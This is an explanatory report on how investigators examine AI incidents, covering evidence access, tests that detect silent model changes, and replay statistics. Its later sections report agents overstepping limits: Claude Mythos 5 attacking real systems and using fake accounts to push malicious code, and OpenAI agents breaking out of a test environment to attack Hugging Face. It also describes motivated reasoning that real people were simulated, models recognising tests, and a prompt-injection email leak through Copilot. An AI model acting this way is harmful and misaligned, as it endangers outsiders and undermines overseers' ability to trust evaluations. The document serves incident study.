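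Ezell and colleagues concluded from public information that the code around the model had failed to catch both the malicious incoming email and the outgoing confidential data. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. To settle this and judge the repair, investigators would need the activity logs, reasoning traces and change logs that the researchers ask for. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer, so even the reasoning traces might not settle the question.

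The change logs matter most for future safety because they could show how Microsoft repaired Copilot. If Microsoft only trained a filter to recognise emails like the one in the report, an attacker might get round it by rewording the instructions, which would not work if Copilot could no longer send confidential data to outsiders at all. People outside Microsoft can test the repaired Copilot with their own emails, and one successful leak would prove the repair incomplete. A hundred failed attempts would be reassuring but would not reveal which kind of repair Microsoft had made.

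### When a developer corrects itself

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, through an internet connection that should have been closed. It described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Later that year, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation after running further experiments on models and transcripts it had kept.

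By September Anthropic no longer accepted its earlier account of what Claude believed. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It looked for a root cause in training but did not find a definitive one.

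Anthropic could not have run these experiments on a replacement model. When it tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, both took harmful actions substantially less often. This helps in judging whether the newer models are safer, but an investigator who had only those models would have underestimated how readily Mythos 5 attacked.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company found a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from a wider selection and found no others as serious. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access to its staff and records for an initial eight weeks.

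OpenAI gave outsiders narrower access to a more serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. The groups received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

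OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole period but leaves out the prompt that its researchers gave the agents and contains no code. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, includes lines of code and evidence from its own systems. Records like these let others check part of a developer's account against evidence the developer never controlled, but few people harmed by an AI model have them.

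Neither source could substitute for access to the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity, and even its own researchers could not use it. That was a reasonable precaution after an attack like this one, and encryption need not destroy anything. But METR and Redwood could not question the model or restart it partway through a transcript, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to find out what would have made it stop.

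## Version names and outside tests that detect unannounced model changes

METR and Redwood knew which model they couldn't question, but people outside a company often don't. If a provider changes a hosted model without announcing it, the only evidence outsiders have is the name they used to reach the model and the answers it gave.

### Pinned versions and aliases

Customers who build products on a hosted model put its name in every request. With OpenAI, that name can be a pinned version or an alias. A pinned version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, includes a date, and OpenAI documents it as fixed. An alias, such as gpt-4o, leads to whichever version OpenAI chooses at the time, which isn't always the newest. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, found evidence that in spring 2026 gpt-4o still led to the August 2024 version, although customers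 could request one from November 2024. An investigator whose records give only the name "gpt-4o" therefore needs the date of the incident and a history of which versions the alias led to.

Companies that host openly published models often label them with the publisher's own name and version number, which looks like a pinned version but may not work like one. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model and receiving the new one. Replicate's version labels are stricter because it computes each one from the version's contents.

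A customer who pins a version can reasonably expect the same trained model every time. The rest of the deployed version may still change:

- **Filters.** A provider can tighten the filters around a model after someone finds a new way to misuse it, and the same request may then get a refusal.
- **Routing.** A provider can send requests to different servers, as Anthropic did by mistake in August 2025, or to a cheaper model at busy times.
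- **Numerical precision.** A host can round the weights more coarsely to save money.
- **System prompts in consumer apps.** Customers who call a model directly normally write their own system prompt. People who use an app get the developer's, which can change at any time.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for managing such updates, warns that providers also change a model's weights without changing the address that customers use.

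App users rarely see a dated name. In the flattery episode of April 2025, ChatGPT showed the label "GPT-4o" before, during and after the rollback. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. But Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

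Some responses from OpenAI's models include a short code, called a system fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, always sending the same prompt from the same account. They would have expected one code per pinned name if each led to a single configuration. The pinned version with the fewest codes returned 37, and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. No single code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of any model's responses.

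They conclude that the codes can't serve as a stable reference, which seems right. The codes are much weaker evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what a code covers, and a new one might mean only that a different group of servers handled the request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the monitoring study that reported 37 suspected changes, detected none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints it covered in 2025, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer programming interface.

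### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions of a model is now history, but critics found faults in it that later testers still have to avoid. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions under separate names, so the researchers were comparing two known releases, not detecting a silent update. These scores come from their revised paper of October 2023:

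| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (correct) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle (correct) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (answered) | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Questions needing several facts (exact match) | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
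| Writing code (runs as delivered and passes tests) | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical exam (correct) | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (exact match) | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

The first version of the paper, from July, reported a larger drop, with GPT-4 correctly labelling 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4 percent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

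Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that there was no evidence of lost capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task.

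They argued more broadly that a model can have a capability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Later fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, changes how a model responds. In the coding test, for example, the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the researchers had counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

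Chen and colleagues responded in their revision by adding 500 composite numbers and rescoring the code. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's coding score rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. They still considered the formatting a problem because the prompt had asked for code only and the formatting marks would break any program that ran the answer directly.

On prime numbers, GPT-4's score still fell by 33 percentage points. Most of the fall seems to have occurred because the June version didn't follow the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers left out that instruction, the score fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent between the two versions.

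The March version's 84 percent was also partly due to the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. The March version labelled about 70 percent of the composites correctly, and it could have achieved most of that by checking only the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, which removes that shortcut.

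I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper didn't show a loss of capability. Zaharia confirmed to them that the researchers weren't alleging deliberate degradation. For an incident investigator, though, the change in behaviour often matters more. If a medical app relies on a model to follow a formatting instruction and an update stops the model from following it, the app can fail a patient even if a different prompt would have worked.

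The dispute was also unusually easy to settle because OpenAI still offered both versions, so the critics could test each one on their own numbers. At the time, OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months.

### Telling a change from chance

A model can give different answers to the same question without having changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on the March version of GPT-3.5, 2.8 percent of the answers differed, and two runs on the June version differed by 7.0 percent. Between the two versions, 27 percent of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

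Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts before and after a suspected change, measures how much the two sets of answers differ, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model to pick "red" or "blue" 100 times in March and gets 60 reds. She asks 100 times in June and gets 40. To find out how large a gap chance alone can produce, she shuffles all 200 answers into two random piles of 100 and records the difference in the number of reds. She repeats this several thousand times. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which month an answer came from, and the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. Shuffling produces a gap of 20 or more only about 7 times in 1,000, so she has good evidence of a change. If she had collected only 20 answers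 each time, with 12 reds and then 8, shuffling would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, so she would have almost no evidence of a change.

She also has to decide how rare a gap must be before she raises an alarm. A common cut-off is 5 percent, which means accepting a false alarm in up to one of every 20 tests on an unchanged model. A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Here is how often she would miss a smaller change, in which the true share of reds falls from 60 to 50 percent:

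| Answers collected each time | False alarms allowed | Real changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 74% |
| 500 | 5% | about 12% |
| 500 | 0.1% | about 56% |

The strict cut-off matters if she wants to monitor the model continuously. Testing hourly for a year would take 8,760 tests, and with a 5 percent cut-off she could expect more than 400 false alarms. With a 0.1 percent cut-off she could expect about nine, but each test would miss this change more than half the time. She would probably still find it within a few hours by repeating the test, but she would know less precisely when it happened. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a problem of limiting false alarms while keeping the delay in detection short.

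### Comparing whole answers

Real answers are long enough that two are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore lined up pairs of answers and counted the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of a word). If answers from the same source match at more positions than answers from different sources do, the two sources probably differ.

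They tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts with about 10 answers to each. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it detected a typical alteration, such as coarser rounding of the weights or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4 percent of the time. It did much worse on the mildest rounding they tried.

They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's openly published Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of its models deviated as much as if the company had swapped in a different model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter a model's answers.

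Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and adds that Together had no access to the results before publication. The researchers also published their code so others could repeat the tests.

The result concerns whether hosts ran the published model, not whether a model changed over time. Gao and colleagues could compare the hosts with Meta's weights because anyone can download them. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for GPT or Claude, so a tester has to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

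### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Researchers have since made such tests cheap enough to run every hour by using the probabilities that some providers report with an answer, which cover the model's most likely choices for each token. If the chance of "red" drops from 60 to 58 percent, a tester who sees these probabilities might need only a few answers to notice, but would need thousands without them.

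*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that detects changes from the log probabilities of a one-token answer to the prompt "x". The researchers slightly altered five open models and measured how well each method distinguished them from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.92, against 0.67 for Model Equality Testing, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

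The researchers couldn't know when a model on a live service had really changed, so they set a very high bar for reporting a change. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in openly published models, where customers might expect the most stability. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

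The main drawback is that few providers report the probabilities. The researchers could get them from only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers. Several of the same researchers therefore worked on a test that needs only the text of the answers.

A model set to its lowest randomness nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model may produce either one. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. A very small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears. The researchers find border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

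Three answers to one border input aren't enough for a reliable check. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over five border inputs. This method scored about 0.9 on a similar set of altered models and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, whereas the best adaptation of Model Equality Testing cost $67 and scored 0.88.

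They then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral, which gives some independent confirmation that the method works. Two more, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model. The other five are unexplained. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, against 0.9 in the earlier study, but this sample favoured cheap endpoints and the two studies used different thresholds.

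Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a heavier test that sends 800 short requests at each check and adds up the evidence across checks. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and coarser rounding at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness setting.

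The same test gave very different results for companies hosting the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 it found no changes in the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change. In December the test flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a provider has explained a change that outsiders detected.

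The newest method can also suggest which model is answering. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, studied relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. Their test uses five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. A check takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. With 16 current models, the test reliably detected when one was replaced by another, including within the same family. But a changed system prompt or setting could also trigger it when the model was the same.

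### What outside tests can't recover

With these methods, an investigator can learn that the model she is examining probably isn't the one involved in the incident, and roughly when it changed. But none of the tests can identify the cause by itself. A failed machine and a hurried safety repair can trigger the same alarm, and Parasail's customers learned the cause only because the company told them.

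A test that detects no change is also only limited evidence that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on resold models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A repair made after an incident can easily affect only prompts outside that sample. If a developer adds a filter that blocks one kind of dangerous medical advice, the model's answer to "x" will probably stay the same. To detect the filter, someone would have needed to collect answers to that kind of medical question before the incident, when there was no particular reason to.

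These tests can also miss brief changes. Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so their live monitoring would have ignored a fault like the one that affected Grok for 16 hours in July 2025. A shorter minimum would have meant more false alarms. Most of these tests also query models directly, so they can't detect changes a developer makes to the system prompt in its own app.

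A provider could also try to hide a change by recognising tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that answer suspected test questions with the genuine model, or mix genuine and substitute answers to make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but its method requires full access to a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Providers can also block tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token tests on OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own service.

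Most importantly, every test needs answers from before the change, and an investigator who arrives afterwards can't collect them. She may have the conversation in which the harm occurred, but it usually contains only one answer to each prompt, which is little evidence of how often the old version would have responded that way. Her best hope is that someone else was already monitoring the same endpoint. Leshin and colleagues publish a running record of the changes they detect, which she could check against the date of the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators with no inside access to preserve transcripts, timestamps and the version name, which at least lets her match the incident to such a record.

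Even a large archive of old answers can't replace the old version, which she would still need for a replay.

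## Replaying an incident: when the same input gives a different output

Suppose the developer has kept the old weights, system prompt and settings, and gives them to the investigator, who runs the user's exact words through the model again. This time the model gives a harmless answer. A hosted model often gives different answers to the same input, so this doesn't mean that the user invented the harmful answer or that the developer handed over the wrong model.

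### Random choices and rounding errors

Most of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token partly at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Each token affects those after it, so one different choice early on can make the rest of the answer very different.

The same input often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, because of rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and after adding another 0.4 it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

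Running a model involves a huge number of such sums, and the chips process many users' requests together in a batch. To keep the chips busy, the serving software divides the sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, as in the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues look for, a rounding error can decide which one ranks first.

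Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They gave Qwen3-235B, an openly published model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

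The researchers then rewrote the code that performs the sums so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software was slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one chip, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds and the first repeatable version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard software.

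Others have since reduced the slowdown. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on the same method and reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes limiting the extra work to the requests that need repeatable answers. Its software generates tokens as usual, recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that don't match.

Repeatable software helps an investigator most if the developer was already running it at the time of the incident. If the developer installs it afterwards, the replays will match one another but not necessarily the incident. Suppose the repeatable version in the Feynman test always wrote "Queens". Someone investigating one of the eight "New York City" answers could have run it a million times without seeing that answer, and might have concluded that the model never gave it.

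The method doesn't make different kinds of chip produce the same output either. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a small reasoning model's accuracy could vary by up to 9 percent at temperature zero, depending on the batch size and the number and type of chips.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

An investigator usually can't count on an exact repetition, so she has to run the old version many times and estimate how often it fails. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that none of n runs fails is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

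If a failure has a one in a thousand chance of occurring on each run, a hundred replays have only a 9.5 percent chance of showing it, and a thousand have a 63 percent chance. An investigator would need about 3,000 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A failure this rare can still matter a great deal, because a service that handles a million similar requests a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily.

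If none of her n runs fails, she can also rule out any failure rate that would give this result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Replays, all clean | Highest failure rate she can't rule out | Chance that they would have shown a 1-in-1,000 failure |
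|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

(For one run and ten runs the table gives the exact figure, because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.)

One clean replay therefore clears nothing. It is compatible with a model that fails 95 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a repair. Suppose the old version failed once in a thousand runs, and the developer runs the new one a thousand times without a failure. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because there was a 37 percent chance of the same result even if the update did nothing.

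The incident is also a poor guide to the failure rate, because the investigator is looking at this conversation only because it went wrong and doesn't know how many similar ones went well.

A good outcome can be just as unrepresentative. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an internal research model stopped attacking after concluding that the target systems were real. When Anthropic reran it from different points in the transcript, the model usually kept attacking, and the company wrote that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Someone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more careful than it was.

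### What an agent adds

A chatbot's answer depends mainly on the text it receives. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, also depends on whatever it finds along the way. To replay its run, an investigator has to restore those surroundings or simulate them:

- web pages and search results, which may have changed since
- the responses of each tool, including error messages and delays
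- the agent's memory of its earlier work
- the actions of other people, such as someone who answered its email

Small details can matter. In the case below, one of a model's stated reasons for thinking it was in a simulation was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year.

The simplest approach is to play back the recorded responses. This works as long as the agent repeats its original actions. Once it sends a different command, there is no recorded response, much as a crash recording stops being a fair test once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did. The investigator then has to make up a response, and the result depends partly on how realistic that response is. She could connect the agent to the live internet instead, but the pages may have changed since the incident and the agent might harm someone again.

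An agent's memory can also make an incident hard to replay. An agent that works for hours produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces older material with a summary, which engineers call compaction. From then on, the model works from the summary. If it wrote something false there, such as that a real person was fictional, it later treats it as established fact. An investigator who has the full transcript but not the summaries doesn't know what text the model was given. She can't reliably reproduce the summaries either, because a new summary of the same work may leave out or add something important.

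### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, dealt with these problems when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it was giving models capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet open and turned off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

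Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI found no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. At that rate, repeating the evaluation once would have had a 79 percent chance of showing nothing wrong, and five repeats would all have been clean about 31 percent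 of the time.

That 21 percent is an average over different conditions. The instructions for some challenges mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. An investigator who corrected the instructions before a replay might have removed one of the conditions that made the model misbehave.

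### How AISI replayed it

Mythos 5 was still available, so AISI could run the model itself. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* how they restarted it partway through the worst run. They compacted the transcript at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, edited the resulting summary and let the model continue.

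A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's commands, using information from the original transcripts where it could. The simulator relied on Claude Opus 5, which also judged whether each run counted as an attack and was itself one of the models under test. This setup made hundreds of runs practical, but any errors by Opus 5 could have affected both the simulated responses and the scores.

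The researchers mainly varied the evidence that the developer was a real person. They wrote 16 clarifications, such as that the model was on the live internet, that the developer was outside the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people. They started with no clarifications and added two at a time until they had included all 16, running each model 25 times at each step, for 225 runs per model.

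None of these runs was an exact replay. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and the researchers replaced those words in every version. So even in the runs with no clarifications, Mythos 5 started with a more accurate account than it had in July.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have submitted malicious code in every run. When they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

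The result of three in 25 shows why the number of runs matters. A single replay with that instruction would have had about an 88 percent chance of not showing the behavior, and AISI might then have reported that a clear instruction stops the model. Even with 25 runs, the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 percent.

When the researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the developer, it usually answered, after about four clarifications, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task from the same summary, it attacked as often as before. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training against harmful behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't test this without details of the training.

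Interviewing a preserved model can mislead investigators. An investigator who had only asked Mythos 5 what it would do could have been falsely reassured.

Replaying only part of a run can be similarly misleading. Anthropic assessed a separate incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and showed the model individual tool responses from the run without the preceding context. The model was much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system than it had been during the incident.

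### Did the simulation mislead the model?

Mythos 5 often wrote that the developer was simulated. This could have been correct, since the surroundings in AISI's replay really were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this possibility. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, they asked the model about the developer after every turn, and it answered "simulated" more often as the attack went on. They then had Opus 5 review the tool responses from those runs. The responses were evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for it in one. In just 9 percent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its tool responses were simulated.

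The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered invalid, all for the conclusion that the developer was simulated. The most common, in 90 percent of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep one. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model in the comparison. The researchers conclude that it probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

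This is fairly strong evidence about how the model behaves but weaker evidence about why. Most of it comes from the model's written reasoning and answers, which the researchers acknowledge may not match the process that produced its actions. The behavioural result depends less on the model's account of itself, because the attacks continued after the researchers changed the evidence.

### Running newer models in the same scenario

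AISI also ran newer models from the same summary. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in 225 runs, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on how often it would do so is about 1.3 percent. But those runs were spread over nine levels of clarification, and only 25 started from the summary with no clarifications, which is the version closest to the original. For those 25 runs alone, the upper limit is about 11 percent.

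The newer models also started partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had planned and begun, so the replay could show whether they would abandon it, but not whether they would have started one themselves. To test that, AISI built 100 simulated challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and measured how often the models went on to attack an outsider. The table gives the share of runs in which models tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

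| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
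| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or scope |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

The true rates behind these zeros could also be higher than the calculated limits. For Opus 5.5, 3/n gives a limit of 1 percent, but the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 challenges. If a model tends to do the same thing every time it attempts a given challenge, the runs aren't independent. In the extreme case they count as only 100 runs, and the limit is 3 percent. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

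A newer model also does not always behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models.

In Anthropic's replica of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. In AISI's challenges, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1 percent of runs or fewer. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both results could be right. A developer who reported only that its new model failed in 1 percent of replays would leave out most of what a reader needs to know, including the scenario and which actions counted as failures.

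### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

Anthropic and AISI both published their assessments of the July incident on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

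AISI has evidence for its doubt. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of its runs on the 100 challenges that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer Claude models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and the newer models were much better at this too. After reading transcripts from the replay of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also think test awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well there.

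Anthropic has some support for its view. In its September assessment, it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of the training. The newer models may therefore plausibly have really improved, but this finding doesn't show how much of the difference in AISI's results came from training.

A partial check would be to look only at the runs in which a newer model never mentioned a test. If it rarely attacked in those runs either, awareness of being tested would be a less likely explanation. But a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour, and those runs may have been unusual in other ways.

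A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm to follow, which pushes the results in the opposite direction. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool responses were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason. Anthropic is also cautious about such results. It found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in its replica only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true.

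AISI recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems sensible after an incident in which a model described real people as part of a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that 0.76 percent of its internal traffic showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

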